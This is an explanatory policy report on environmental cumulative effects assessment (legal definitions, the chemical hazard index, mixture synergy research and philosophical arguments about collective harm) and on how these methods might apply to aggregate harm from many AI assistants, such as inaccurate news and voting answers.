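# Assessing aggregate harm from many individually acceptable AI deployments: what environmental cumulative assessment offers

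## What cumulative assessment is and what it is asked to do for AI

Cumulative effects assessment is a branch of environmental impact assessment, the study of what a proposed project will do to its surroundings. Regulators and consultants use it to estimate the combined effect of many human activities on a river, a forest or an animal population, even when each activity has passed its own review. The practice began in the United States and Canada in the 1970s, and most countries with an environmental assessment law now have some version of it. More recently, several writers on AI policy have described a similar problem, in which many AI systems, each lawful and tolerable alone, may together change how a population learns about the world.

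The environmental problem is easiest to see in a river. The *Cumulative Effects Assessment Practitioners Guide* (Hegmann, Cocklin and colleagues, 1999), a handbook for Canadian assessors, includes among its examples of a cumulative effect the combined loss of flow when farms, towns and factories all draw water from the same river. Suppose the river carries 100 units of water in a dry month, its fish need 60, and each applicant wants one. An official who compares the river with and without a single withdrawal sees a change of one or two percent, which may be too small for the gauge to register, and grants the permit. The official treats each later application the same way. The forty-first permit takes the river below what the fish need, even though the application looks no different from the first.

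Another example is a country where several companies lawfully offer AI assistants and people use them to ask about the news. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Professional journalists rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. According to the German broadcaster DW, one of 22 media organisations that took part, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent contained major factual errors.

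In a narrower test just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for a nonprofit, put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong. In 5.9 percent of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

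These studies assess chatbots' answers but not how many people read them or what those people went on to believe, so the combined effect on the country remains unmeasured. One finding of the voting study suggests that the problem is not cumulative, because two of the seven products, Claude and Copilot, accounted for three-quarters of the clear errors. When a few sources cause most of a problem, they can be identified and dealt with without a theory of cumulative effects. But the comparison also depends on how many people use each product. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. If ChatGPT had ten times Claude's traffic, it would still give three times as many wrong answers. The potential audience is large, since about half of American adults report using chatbots and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them (McQue,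 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

In this report, a *deployment* is one AI system that one operator uses for one purpose, such as a newspaper's chatbot. A project or deployment is *individually acceptable* if it passes whatever test the rules apply to it on its own. That doesn't mean it is good, since nearly everything passes where the rules demand little. *Aggregate harm* is harm that many actions produce together, whether or not any one of them does noticeable harm. A *cumulative effect* is a change that one action causes in combination with other past, present and future actions. The two ideas overlap, but an assessor looking for cumulative effects starts from one action, usually the one awaiting a decision, and works outward. Cumulative effects can also be good. *Cumulative Effects Assessment*, a short guide from the International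 Association for Impact Assessment, mentions steadier local economies and higher rates of education as desirable ones.

The *valued component* is what the assessment is meant to protect, such as the fish in a river or the accuracy of public information. The *information environment* is all the sources, channels and tools through which a population learns about the world. *Exposure* is what people actually read, hear or are told, rather than what anyone produces.

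### Assessments, permits and findings of significance

An impact assessment begins before the authorities decide on a project and runs through several stages, which *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts* (Nelson and Shirley, 2022) sets out. Officials first screen the project to see whether it needs a study. They then settle the study's scope, meaning which parts of the environment it will cover, what condition those parts are in now, and what alternatives to the project exist. Specialists predict and evaluate the effects, the public comments, and the authority decides. Afterwards, somebody is supposed to check whether the predictions came true.

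After the study and before granting a permit, the authority judges whether the predicted effects are significant, meaning serious enough to have legal consequences. Under the US regulations of 1978, reprinted in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Terminology and Index* (2010), an agency could begin with a short public document. This led either to a full environmental impact statement or to a "finding of no significant impact", in which the agency gave its reasons for going no further. To reach that finding, officials had to weigh the project's setting and the severity of its effects, using ten considerations to judge severity. Under the seventh, which covered actions whose effects are insignificant individually but significant together, an agency could not avoid a finding of significance by taking an action and "breaking it down into small component parts".

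Canada linked the judgement more closely to the permit. Under section 20 of the 1992 *Canadian Environmental Assessment Act* (Department of Justice Canada), an authority could let a project proceed if significant adverse effects were unlikely after mitigation measures. If such effects were likely and the circumstances could not justify them, the authority had to refuse permission. Doubtful cases went to the minister, who would refer them to a mediator or a review panel.

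The outcome depends heavily on how officials treat other people's projects. Ordinary assessment, as Nelson and Shirley describe it, tends to treat them as part of the existing conditions. On the hypothetical river, the forty earlier withdrawals would count as the river's current state, and the forty-first applicant would answer for only one unit. A cumulative assessment identifies the contributors to those conditions, so that officials can see who took the water and who plans to take more.

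Even then, an assessor can go wrong by comparing a project's effects with those of other contributors. If forty units are already gone, losing one more looks trivial. The IAIA guide warns against this comparison and tells assessors to evaluate a project's effects in addition to those of other actions, because the fish experience the combined effect.

### The American and Canadian definitions

The 1978 regulations defined a cumulative impact as the extra effect of a proposed action when "added to" the effects of other actions, whether these lie in the past, are under way or are "reasonably foreseeable", and no matter which agency or person undertakes them. They added that such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". Section 16 of the Canadian statute required every assessment to consider the cumulative environmental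 effects that a project would probably have "in combination with" others, counting both those that people had already carried out and those that "will be carried out".

The two texts differ first in how they combine effects. "Added to" suggests a sum, while "in combination with" can also cover effects that amplify each other. For example, a factory's warm waste water may do more damage in a river that farms have already half drained than in a full one. Nelson and Shirley report that scientists generally count both kinds as cumulative, but national laws are inconsistent. Some cover both, some define "cumulative" and "synergistic" effects separately, and some mention only synergistic effects. In practice, the wording need not constrain an assessor much. Hegmann and colleagues recommend starting with simple addition and moving to a more complex analysis where effects interact, or explaining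 why that is not possible.

They also differ about the future. An American agency had to consider whatever it could reasonably foresee. Read literally, the Canadian phrase covers only projects that will go ahead, which could exclude a mine that a company has announced but may abandon. The Canadian handbook narrowed this gap by advising that assessors must include approved projects, and should include announced and reasonably foreseeable ones that might affect the same valued components, if enough information exists to assess them. But this was guidance, and according to its preface the handbook could not impose requirements beyond those in the statute.

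Finally, the Canadian section has no counterpart to the American sentence about individually minor actions. The idea was familiar in Canada, and the handbook opens with it, but the American rule put it into law. That sentence is the part of the rule most relevant to AI, because it describes harm that can arise without any single contributor doing anything wrong.

Both definitions start from a proposed action that an authority has to consider. If nobody has to apply for approval, there is no legal occasion to assess the total effect.

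### How the requirement spread

Environmental impact assessment began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which made federal agencies study the environmental consequences of their major actions. According to IAIA's *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management*, agencies in the early 1970s were handling several applications for similar projects close together and realised they had to consider them jointly. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the Act, used the term "cumulative effects" in guidelines in 1973 and issued its formal definition in November 1978.

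A definition did not tell anyone how to do the work. During the 1980s and 1990s American and Canadian studies came to include cumulative effects regularly, and opponents of projects began to challenge the results in US courts. The lack of any settled procedure was often a central issue in those cases, and in the late 1990s the American and Canadian authorities each published step-by-step guidance. The steps that emerged are much the same everywhere:

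1. Choose the valued components and estimate what the project will do to them.
2. Identify the other past, present and foreseeable actions that affect the same components.
3. Establish what condition the components are in and how it has been changing.
4. Work out the combined effect.
5. Judge whether it is significant.
6. Plan how to reduce it, together with the other contributors where several share the blame.

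Canada's Parliament passed its statute in 1992, and the requirement took effect in 1995. The replacement acts of 2012 and 2019 kept it in nearly the same wording, according to Olagunju, Appiah and colleagues in *Cumulative effects assessment requirements in selected developed and developing countries*.

The European Union went further in 2001 with Directive 2001/42/EC, which requires public authorities to assess certain plans and programmes, such as those for land use, transport or energy, before adopting them. The authorities must describe cumulative effects, among others. This is *strategic assessment*, the assessment of a plan, region or sector before anyone proposes individual projects. In the river example, the authorities would decide how much water all users together may take before the first farmer applies.

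Nelson and Shirley searched the laws of 195 nations and could confirm a national assessment law in 186. Of those, 113 (61 percent) had provisions on cumulative effects. They think this is probably an undercount, because they left out provincial laws, laws for single industries and anything unavailable online. The figure doesn't measure how well the laws are implemented. Nelson and Shirley blame poor implementation for much unrealised potential, and Olagunju and colleagues call Canadian practice "at best deficient". In the United States, the 1978 definition no longer has force because the federal government has repealed the regulations that contained it, according to *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* from Caltrans, California's transport department.

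### The same question about AI

Developers and regulators, too, mostly judge AI systems one at a time. Developers test a model before release, and regulators who have the power check a product against the rules for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a wider view because deployments may interact with social, economic and political structures to create risks that "individual system evaluations might miss". It adds that audits of whole systems in their setting are still uncommon.

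Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) uses the language closest to that of the environmental regulators. In *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), it argues that EU rules on AI and digital services target identifiable harm to individuals and largely fail to address the combined impact of "many individually lawful platform design and optimisation decisions". Even if each decision complies with the rules, together they may shape what people see and how they behave, in ways that are hard to trace to any one company. The Board mainly analyses a gap in the law. It reviews some research on persuasion and misinformation but does not measure the total effect.

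In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguished the harm AI does to individuals from harm to groups and harm to society, and looked to environmental law for ways to address societal harm. These included rights to information, to a hearing in court and to take part in public decisions, which people could use without first proving that they had been harmed themselves. Such rights would help a citizen who suspected that the total harm was too high, but they do not provide a method for working out the total.

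The question is whether environmental assessment can supply that method. Its practitioners have had about fifty years to work out how to choose a valued component, how to fix the *baseline* (the state from which they measure change), how to set a *limit* on the total effect that the component may bear, and what to do about contributors who each say, truthfully, that their own share makes no difference. These tasks are hard even for a river, where there is a common unit of measurement and an official must sign each permit. They are harder for a country's news assistants, because there is no agreed unit for adding a wrong polling date to a garbled quotation, and in most places a company needs no permit to launch another chatbot.

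## How acceptable acts add up to harm

Projects that each pass their own review can together damage a river or a forest in three ways. Their effects may add up, amplify each other, or push the system past a point where it changes abruptly.

### Additive, synergistic and threshold effects

Effects are *additive* if each contributor causes the same amount of change regardless of what the others do. When one quarry clears three hectares of forest and another clears five, the forest is eight hectares smaller. Effects are *synergistic* if the combined effect is larger than an additive calculation predicts, and *antagonistic* if it is smaller. Some pesticides, for example, disable the enzymes an insect uses to break down other poisons, so a second pesticide stays in the insect's body longer and does more damage.

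A *response threshold* is a level of stress beyond which a system changes abruptly and may not recover. In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, Duinker and Greig (2006) mention north Atlantic cod, which fishing reduced to a state from which recovery is difficult. They also give an example of two projects that take water from a stream. Suppose that removing up to 70 percent of the flow in a dry period has no detectable effect on the fish. One project takes 40 percent and another takes 35 percent. Either would be harmless alone, but together they take 75 percent, and the effect on the fish is devastating. Both projects pass if their assessors reason that a project with no significant effect of its own cannot have a significant cumulative effect.

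The two water withdrawals, of 40 and 35, do not interact, because their total is exactly 75. Each is harmless alone, but together they cause a disaster, so the total harm is more than the sum of the separate harms. An assessor who calls effects additive therefore has to say whether they mean amounts or harms.

The order of the applications matters too. An official who compares the second project with the stream's current flow, now at 60 percent of the original, will see that taking another 35 would leave only 25. The official who reviewed the first project could have found the problem only by asking who else was likely to want the water. Refusing the second applicant would save the fish, but it would also let the first keep more than half of the water the stream could spare, just because it applied first.

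Other classifications are longer. Noble (2010), in *Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, includes amplifying effects, in which each loss does more damage than the one before. Duinker and Greig helped draw up a similar list but later found such lists unhelpful because, in their view, they imply that cumulative effects are a special class of effect. They think the task is to assess all the stress on a valued component.

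That is surely right for the fish, but the distinctions do show what a review of one project can detect. If harms are additive, a sensitive enough test will detect each project's share, and someone only has to add the shares up. If there is a threshold, even a perfect test will find no harm from a 40 percent withdrawal, because it causes none until another project arrives.

### The hazard index

Toxicologists have the same problem when people take in small amounts of many chemicals. A common way to add them up is to divide each exposure by the level considered safe for that chemical, and then sum the results:

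hazard index = E₁/S₁ + E₂/S₂ + … + Eₙ/Sₙ

Here E is the exposure to a chemical and S is its safe level. A result above 1 means the mixture exceeds the safe level, even if no ingredient does. If a mixture contains ten chemicals, each at a fifth of its safe level, a reviewer who assessed them separately would find a fivefold margin of safety for each one, but the index for the mixture is 10 × 0.2 = 2.

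In April 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made this calculation part of drinking water law, setting a maximum hazard index of 1 for mixtures of four PFAS, a family of very durable industrial chemicals. The agency's reference guide, *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances Hazard Index* (2024), gives a health-based level of 10 parts per trillion for three of them (PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA) and 2,000 for the fourth, PFBS. Water with 4 parts per trillion of each of the first three and 200 of PFBS would score 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.3, which exceeds the limit even though each chemical is at less than half its own level.

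The rule may not last. EPA proposed to withdraw it in May 2026 (*Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS*). The agency had proposed the limit before making a final decision to regulate these chemicals, and it now reads the law as forbidding that order. It objects to the procedure, not to the idea of adding up exposures. A federal appeals court heard arguments in a challenge to the 2024 rule in September 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*.

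An index of 2 does not mean that anybody will fall ill, because regulators usually set safe levels below the doses at which researchers have seen an effect. The index also adds the chemicals together as if they all did the same kind of damage. If one damages the liver and another the lungs, the sum may be a poor measure of the risk to either organ.

### Eight weak chemicals

The index makes sense only if small doses combine even when each is too low to have a visible effect. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "Nothing"*, tested this on yeast cells genetically altered to respond to the hormone oestrogen. They used eight chemicals that weakly imitate oestrogen, including bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics. They mixed the chemicals in proportion to their potency, so that no single one could account for the result, and kept each well below its no-observed-effect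 concentration, the highest concentration at which a test shows no effect. The mixture still produced a substantial response.

Silva and colleagues compared the response with four predictions. The accurate predictions treated the eight chemicals as stronger or weaker versions of a single substance and added up the doses, a method toxicologists call *dose addition* or concentration addition. Adding up the eight separate effects underestimated the response, as did *independent action*, which treats the chemicals as unrelated risks and multiplies the chances of escaping each one.

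A hypothetical example shows why the predictions differ. Suppose one dose of any of the eight chemicals produces 0.5 percent of the maximum response, too little for the test to detect, and the response grows with the square of the dose. Adding the eight effects gives a response of 4 percent. Independent action gives 1 − 0.995⁸, or 3.9 percent. But if all eight chemicals act on the cells as one substance, the cells have received eight doses, and the response is 0.5 × 8², or 32 percent.

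The quotation marks in the study's title are justified, because each ingredient may have had an effect too small for the test to detect. The study also used yeast cells, so its results may not apply to the human body.

Toxicologists have disagreed about whether chemicals at individually harmless doses can cause harm together. *Chemical Mixtures*, a review of the field's history, cites one study that concluded that ingredients below their no-effect doses should, as a rule, cause no concern in combination, and another that suggested low-level mixtures might cause subtle effects that current methods could not detect.

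Later work has strengthened the case for concern. *Anti-androgenic chemicals as a class of related substances with cumulative toxicological effects* (2022), by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, describes an experiment with 15 chemicals that block male hormones. The dose of each chemical was below a level at which researchers had observed no adverse effect. The mixture caused all six adverse effects in the study even at half strength, and one of them at a fifteenth of full strength. *Risk Assessment of Chemical Mixtures in Foods* reports that dose addition is now the default in many regulatory assessments of mixtures, partly because it is simple to calculate and errs on the side of caution.

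### How often synergy occurs

A plain sum of doses understates the harm when chemicals act synergistically, but synergy seems to be fairly rare in pairs of chemicals. Cedergreen (2014), in *Quantifying Synergy*, called a mixture synergistic if it produced a given effect at less than half the concentration that dose addition predicted. By that test, synergy occurred in 7 percent of pesticide pairs, 3 percent of metal pairs and 26 percent of pairs of antifouling agents, which keep barnacles and algae off ships. Predicted and observed concentrations rarely differed by more than tenfold.

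Synergy was also concentrated in a few groups of chemicals. About 95 percent of the synergistic pesticide mixtures contained a member of one of two groups that interfere with the breakdown of other chemicals in the body. The overall percentages may be too high for mixtures in general, since researchers tend to test combinations they already suspect of synergy. But they also usually test hardy laboratory species, which may hide some synergy.

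Martin, Scholze and colleagues (2021), in *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures*, collected 1,220 experiments. The original researchers had reported some departure from additivity in 557 of them, and Martin and colleagues had enough data to recheck 388 of these. Using the same twofold test, they found that 65 percent were additive, 20 percent were synergistic and 15 percent were antagonistic. The 20 percent describes only the rechecked cases, which Martin and colleagues had selected because the original researchers reported an interaction.

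The number of mixtures that count as additive depends a good deal on the definition. When Martin and colleagues applied a stricter standard, allowing a departure of only about 20 to 25 percent, 19 percent of the 388 mixtures counted as additive. The choice of additive model also matters. Among 34 mixtures that earlier researchers had judged by independent action, 21 were synergistic by that model and 8 by dose addition. A single mixture can also be synergistic for one effect and additive for others. In one experiment on rats, four chemicals together caused more genital malformations than dose addition predicted, but their other effects on the same animals were additive.

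Few mixture experiments reproduce ordinary exposures. In Martin and colleagues' collection, only 6.3 percent of experiments tested mixtures at levels found in the environment, and about 80 percent tested just two or three chemicals. *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health* notes that most reports of synergy concern concentrations above those people typically encounter, though it also mentions newer studies that found synergy at ordinary levels.

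Chemicals may also be a poor guide to combinations of different kinds of stress. *Quantifying synergistic interactions*, which pools studies of organisms exposed to both a chemical and a parasite, found synergy in 77 percent of combinations. That figure includes any excess over predicted mortality, however small, so it isn't directly comparable with Cedergreen's, but it is high enough to suggest that synergy may not be as rare outside chemical mixtures. Reviews of other ecological stresses report rates of synergy from 4 to 68 percent, depending on the species, the outcome and the model.

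Effects can also combine indirectly. If one chemical kills a predator and another harms its prey, together they can change the whole community even if no animal is exposed to both. A European guide to assessing chemical mixtures, *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk*, warns that such indirect effects can look like synergy.

An assessor can reasonably add up the amounts first, then look for interactions where a mechanism is known. Individually acceptable acts can cause harm together without synergy. The amounts of water added up in Duinker and Greig's stream, as did the doses in the yeast experiment.

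### The tyranny of small decisions

People may approve every step towards an outcome that they would have rejected as a whole. In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn gives the example of Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger railway because travellers increasingly drove or flew. The train had been the one reliable way in and out of town in all weathers, and residents might gladly have paid something to keep it available. But nobody offered them that choice, and each traveller decided only how to make the next trip.

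Kahn argued that the purchases of a hundred people can produce a result that the same people would have voted down, and he treated this as a market failure. In the Ithaca case, the people who lost the train were largely those whose choices had ended it, so the example doesn't quite show people harming others.

In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), the ecologist William Odum applied the phrase to nature, where the losses spread more widely. He wrote that hundreds of decisions about small pieces of land destroyed almost half the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts between 1950 and 1970, though nobody planned it. He also described how the Florida Everglades lost water through many separate decisions about drainage and development.

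A regulator does not solve the problem if it also makes small decisions. Noble describes about 1,940 square kilometres of prairie and sand dunes in southwest Saskatchewan, with some 1,500 gas wells. Only five proposals there went through a full environmental assessment. All five assessments concluded that the effects would not be significant, and none discussed cumulative effects.

### If no single act makes a difference

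Kahn and Odum explain how people can bring about a bad outcome without choosing it. It is harder to say whether any of them has done wrong, because each can reply that the outcome would have been the same without them. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a story about a thousand torturers.

At first each torturer has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Then the torturers change their method. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. The torturers could defend themselves as follows:

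1. An act is wrong because of its effects only if it makes somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. An act that makes no perceptible difference to anyone's pain makes nobody worse off.
3. No single press of the button makes a perceptible difference to anyone's pain.
4. So no single press is wrong because of its effects.
5. If no single press is wrong, the torturers have done nothing wrong.

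Almost everyone will reject the conclusion, so something in the argument must be false. One of Parfit's answers was that pain can get worse without the victim noticing. A victim may be unable to tell 500 turns from 501, but a thousand turns lead from mild discomfort to agony, and it would be strange if none of them contributed. On this view, each torturer does a very small harm to each of a thousand people.

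Parfit's other answer was that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it does no harm itself. To separate the two answers, Parfit imagined a day when only one torturer comes to work and the victims are already in considerable pain from natural causes. A single press makes the same imperceptible difference as before, but no group is causing the pain. Anyone who still thinks the press is wrong must believe that an imperceptible effect can be a harm.

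The equivalent on a river is a farmer who takes one unit of water when the river is already low because of a drought rather than other farmers' use. Philosophers may disagree about the farmer's guilt, but an assessor has to count the drought's effect because the fish need water regardless of what caused the shortage.

Blaming a set of acts also requires a way to decide which acts belong to it. On the hypothetical river that can spare 40 units, if there are 41 users, any one of them could save the fish by staying away. If there are 45, no one could save the fish alone, but any five could together, and the example gives no reason to single out a particular five. Assessors count everyone who affects the same valued component. This rule determines whom to include, but not how much blame each deserves.

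Shelly Kagan disputed the claim that no single press makes a perceptible difference in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose someone asks a victim after every press how bad the pain is. The answer is "mild" at the start and "severe" at the end, so at least one press must change it, and the victim can report that difference. Kagan concluded that such cases always contain hidden triggers, where most acts have no effect and a few have a large one.

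Kagan argued that since people rarely know which act will be a trigger, they should consider the expected effect. If a shop orders chickens in batches of 25, a customer who buys one has a 1 in 25 chance of setting off an order for 25 more. The expected effect of each purchase is therefore one more chicken ordered, the same as if the shop reordered one chicken after every sale.

Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that a change in what victims report need not reflect a change in what they feel. No sharp boundary separates "mild" from "severe", so a person in a borderline case might give either answer at the same setting. Nefsky also argued that even where triggers exist, the expected harm of an act need not be large enough to condemn it.

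The river example supports the second objection. If a hundred users draw water in a random order and none knows their place, each has a 1 percent chance of being the forty-first. One percent of a fishery may well be worth more than one unit of water. But if everybody knows that sixty others will take water regardless, one user's abstaining cannot save the fish. Each user's expected harm is zero when the total harm is certain, so by Kagan's calculation no one acts wrongly in what looks like the worst case.

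In a later paper, *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky suggested that people can help to bring about an outcome even if it would have happened without them, as long as, when they act, it could still fail because too few people act that way. A farmer who leaves water in the river may be helping the fish if it is still uncertain whether enough others will do the same. Once the loss is certain, this reason for leaving the water also disappears.

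In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg asked how a state that may prohibit only harmful conduct could deal with *accumulative harms* such as air pollution. One car's exhaust may harm nobody, but the exhaust of a million cars does, and banning all driving might do more harm than the pollution. He argued that governments should work out how much pollution is tolerable and regulate the contributors accordingly. Drivers who exceed their allowance then do wrong by breaking a fair rule, and nobody has to show that their exhaust made a particular person ill.

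Feinberg's answer is the most useful one for a regulator. An official can refuse the forty-first permit without deciding between Kagan and Nefsky, but needs a limit on the total and a defensible way of sharing it. Where these don't exist, Feinberg's answer is weaker because a contributor has no allowance to exceed.

### Many contributors and many victims

Aggregate harm differs from one large harm divided among many victims, though the two are easy to confuse. If a bank employee takes one cent from each of ten million accounts, no customer may notice, but the employee has stolen 100,000 dollars. An investigator can find the whole harm by adding up the losses that employee caused. The same approach fails for Duinker and Greig's stream, where a complete study of the 40 percent withdrawal, covering every fish, would still find no harm.

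Parfit's torturers have both features, which makes the case easier than it first appears. Each torturer presses a button that gives each of a thousand victims a thousandth of the full torture. If imperceptible increases in pain are real, each torturer inflicts as much total pain as under the old method, and adding up the pain across victims is enough to show that each one acts wrongly. This reasoning does not work for the river, because all the users affect a single fish population and there are no other victims to add.

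The distinction between harm from one source and harm that adds up across many also matters for AI. If one popular chatbot gives a million people the wrong polling date, the harm is large but has a single source, and testing that chatbot can reveal it. Suppose instead that twenty AI assistants summarise the news, and each draws 2 percent of a local newspaper's readers away from its website. The paper could survive losing 2 percent, but it closes after losing 40. Reviewing each assistant's answers would not reveal the problem, since every answer might be correct.

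## Choosing what to protect and the baseline to measure from

In an ordinary impact assessment, assessors start with a project and work out what it will do to its surroundings. For a cumulative assessment, they start instead with something people want to protect, such as a trout population, and work out what everything together is doing to it. For the local newspaper, this means counting all twenty AI assistants that draw readers away from it.

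When a permit application prompts the assessment, this change of viewpoint is only partial, because the assessor looks beyond the project for causes but still studies only the components that the project affects. Hegmann and colleagues tell assessors to look at effects from the valued component's point of view. In their example, the proposed project affects a bear and water quality, while another project harms a fish. The assessor should include everything else that affects the bear and the water, but leave out the fish unless the bear eats it.

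American federal agencies got their fullest instructions from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook with no legal force. Its eleven steps expand the usual six, with separate steps for choosing the area, choosing the period, and monitoring the results. Many of these technical-looking choices can determine the answer before anyone has collected data.

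### Choosing the components

The valued component, originally the "valued ecosystem component", goes back to Beanlands and Duinker's *An Ecological Framework for Environmental Impact Assessment in Canada* (1983). Hegmann and colleagues credit that report with the idea that a valued component is whatever the participants in a public review consider valuable, whether for ecological, economic, social, aesthetic or ethical reasons.

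Assessors have to choose which species to assess because most developments could affect a great many. For an oil sands project at Cold Lake, Alberta, they used northern pike to represent sport fish, and moose, black bear, lynx and fisher (a relative of the marten) to represent hunted and trapped animals. That list is sensible if the public mainly cares about hunting and fishing, but a species that nobody hunts, and whose needs differ from those of the listed animals, could decline without affecting the result.

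In the stream example, the choice of component can determine whether an assessor looks beyond the first project. One who chooses the fish may find that the project does them no detectable harm and stop there, while one who chooses the flow of water will find a large effect and go on to ask who else is taking water.

This risk is greater if the assessor studies the project alone first, as the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *Assessing Cumulative Environmental Effects under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, 2012* (2018) recommends. This guidance replaced the 1999 handbook for the federal assessments that the agency handled under the 2012 act. Assessors first identify the effects that will remain after the developer has taken measures to reduce them, then use those residual effects to focus the cumulative study. This saves work and is safe where every contribution has a visible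 effect. But if a component responds only past a threshold, a single project may have no visible effect on it, and the assessor may drop the component that most needs a cumulative study.

### How large an area to study

The Council on Environmental Quality recommends starting with the area the project will affect and listing the components there. The assessor then maps where each component occurs beyond that area, and usually studies the largest of these areas. For a migratory bird, the area could include its breeding grounds, wintering grounds and the route between them. A county boundary is usually a poor choice because rivers and animals cross it.

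The size of the study area can make the same project look disastrous or trivial. Suppose a mine will destroy the habitat of 200 animals, and all of them will die. Hegmann and colleagues suggest considering whether those animals belong to a population of 200, 2,000 or 200 million:

| Animals in the study area | Animals lost | Share lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| 200 million | 200 | 0.0001% |

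The mine kills the same number of animals in each case. If the 2,000 animals form one population, 10 percent is informative. If the assessor extends the study area to include other populations that never mix with this one, the percentage falls, but the animals near the mine are no better off. The same can happen with people. The Council's handbook advises assessors to examine smaller communities within the affected area, because averages over a larger population can hide serious effects on poor or minority neighbourhoods.

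An assessor can also change the result without moving the boundary. Eagle Terrace was a proposed 60-hectare housing development in a mountain valley in Canmore, Alberta. According to Hegmann and colleagues, its assessors first measured the loss of songbird habitat as a share of the whole study area. Eagle Terrace would cause a loss of 0.1 percent, and other foreseeable developments 7.2 percent. When the assessors instead compared the losses with the land that remained undisturbed, the figures rose to 0.2 and 17 percent. Eagle Terrace looked minor either way, but the second calculation made the other developments' combined effect look much more serious.

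Studying a larger area can make a project look worse. In 1993 a regulatory board in Alberta considered a proposed resort in the West Castle Valley. To understand its effect on grizzly bears, the assessors had to look at an area more than ten times the size of the original study area, extending into the United States. The evidence suggested that the resort would block one of three corridors linking important habitat to the north and south. The board would let the project proceed only if the authorities rezoned a nearby area for wildland recreation. A study of the resort site alone could have measured the habitat the resort would occupy but missed that the bears needed to pass through it.

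An assessor should extend the study area as far as the component and its connections require, and report the total effect on the component as well as the project's percentage.

### Which other actions to count, and for how long

The assessor includes other actions if they affect the same component. The Council on Environmental Quality gives the example of a proposed power plant upstream of a trout spawning area. An existing mine and a planned logging operation belong in the study because both would affect the spawning area. The assessor would leave out a nearby farming area that also puts sediment in the river, because that sediment enters downstream of where the trout spawn.

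The list can still be long. For the Castle Mountain mine, a precious-metals project in the American West, federal assessors identified about 25 other activities that might affect the same resources. They included grazing leases, other mines, an off-road race and a proposed bullet train between Los Angeles and Las Vegas.

Future projects are harder to choose. The Council criticises the common practice of including only those that have funding or are undergoing environmental review, since this leaves out plausible projects at an earlier stage. But including every proposal would exaggerate the future damage. When it is unclear which projects to include, the Council suggests working out several scenarios. If the second withdrawal on the stream is still a company's plan, for example, the assessor can estimate the effect on the fish with and without it.

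Some projects also lead to others. The planners of a 16-mile highway through the Lackawanna Valley in Pennsylvania expected it to attract industry, shops and housing, which would put more pressure on roads, water supplies and sewers. An assessor who studied only the road would have missed most of this. The highway authorities and local planners drew up a land-use plan for the whole valley.

The period assessed matters for similar reasons. Assessors often stop when the project's own effects fall below a significant level, but a small lingering effect may still combine with the effects of a later project. The Council therefore advises extending the period where such combinations are likely. Hegmann and colleagues offer five possible starting points in the past, from when the proposed project first has an effect to before people disturbed the area. They say that in practice, assessors often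 start with the year they collect their data and include only future projects that are certain to go ahead.

### From causes to a judgement

After deciding what to include, the assessor works out how the actions affect the component. The Council on Environmental Quality recommends drawing a diagram of the causes. A hydroelectric dam, for example, makes the river rise and fall, which erodes and exposes the riverbed. This damages the places where trout spawn and reduces their food supply, so the trout population shrinks. The assessor can then look for other projects that affect any link in the chain, such as a road that washes fine sediment into the spawning gravel.

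A complete diagram soon becomes too complicated to use, so the Council tells assessors to keep only the important links for which they have information. This is practical, but it favours effects that somebody has already studied. If nobody has measured how a pollutant affects young trout, assessors may leave that link out, and readers may assume the pollutant is harmless.

To judge significance, the assessor compares the total effect with a limit or, if there is none, with official goals and the component's history. The American and Canadian handbooks can lead to different conclusions about a place that is already badly damaged. The Council warns that losing half the wetlands in a river basin may make further losses more serious, because the remaining wetlands have to absorb all the floodwater. Hegmann and colleagues say that a new project may be less significant in a heavily disturbed area,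 such as when a pipeline crosses land that already has roads and other rights-of-way.

Both can be right. Each further loss may matter more as a system approaches a threshold, and another project may make little difference once the system has collapsed. However, an assessor who assumes the system has already collapsed can use the existing damage to justify permitting more, and can overlook the possibility of recovery. The Canadian argument therefore needs evidence that little is left to lose and that recovery is unlikely.

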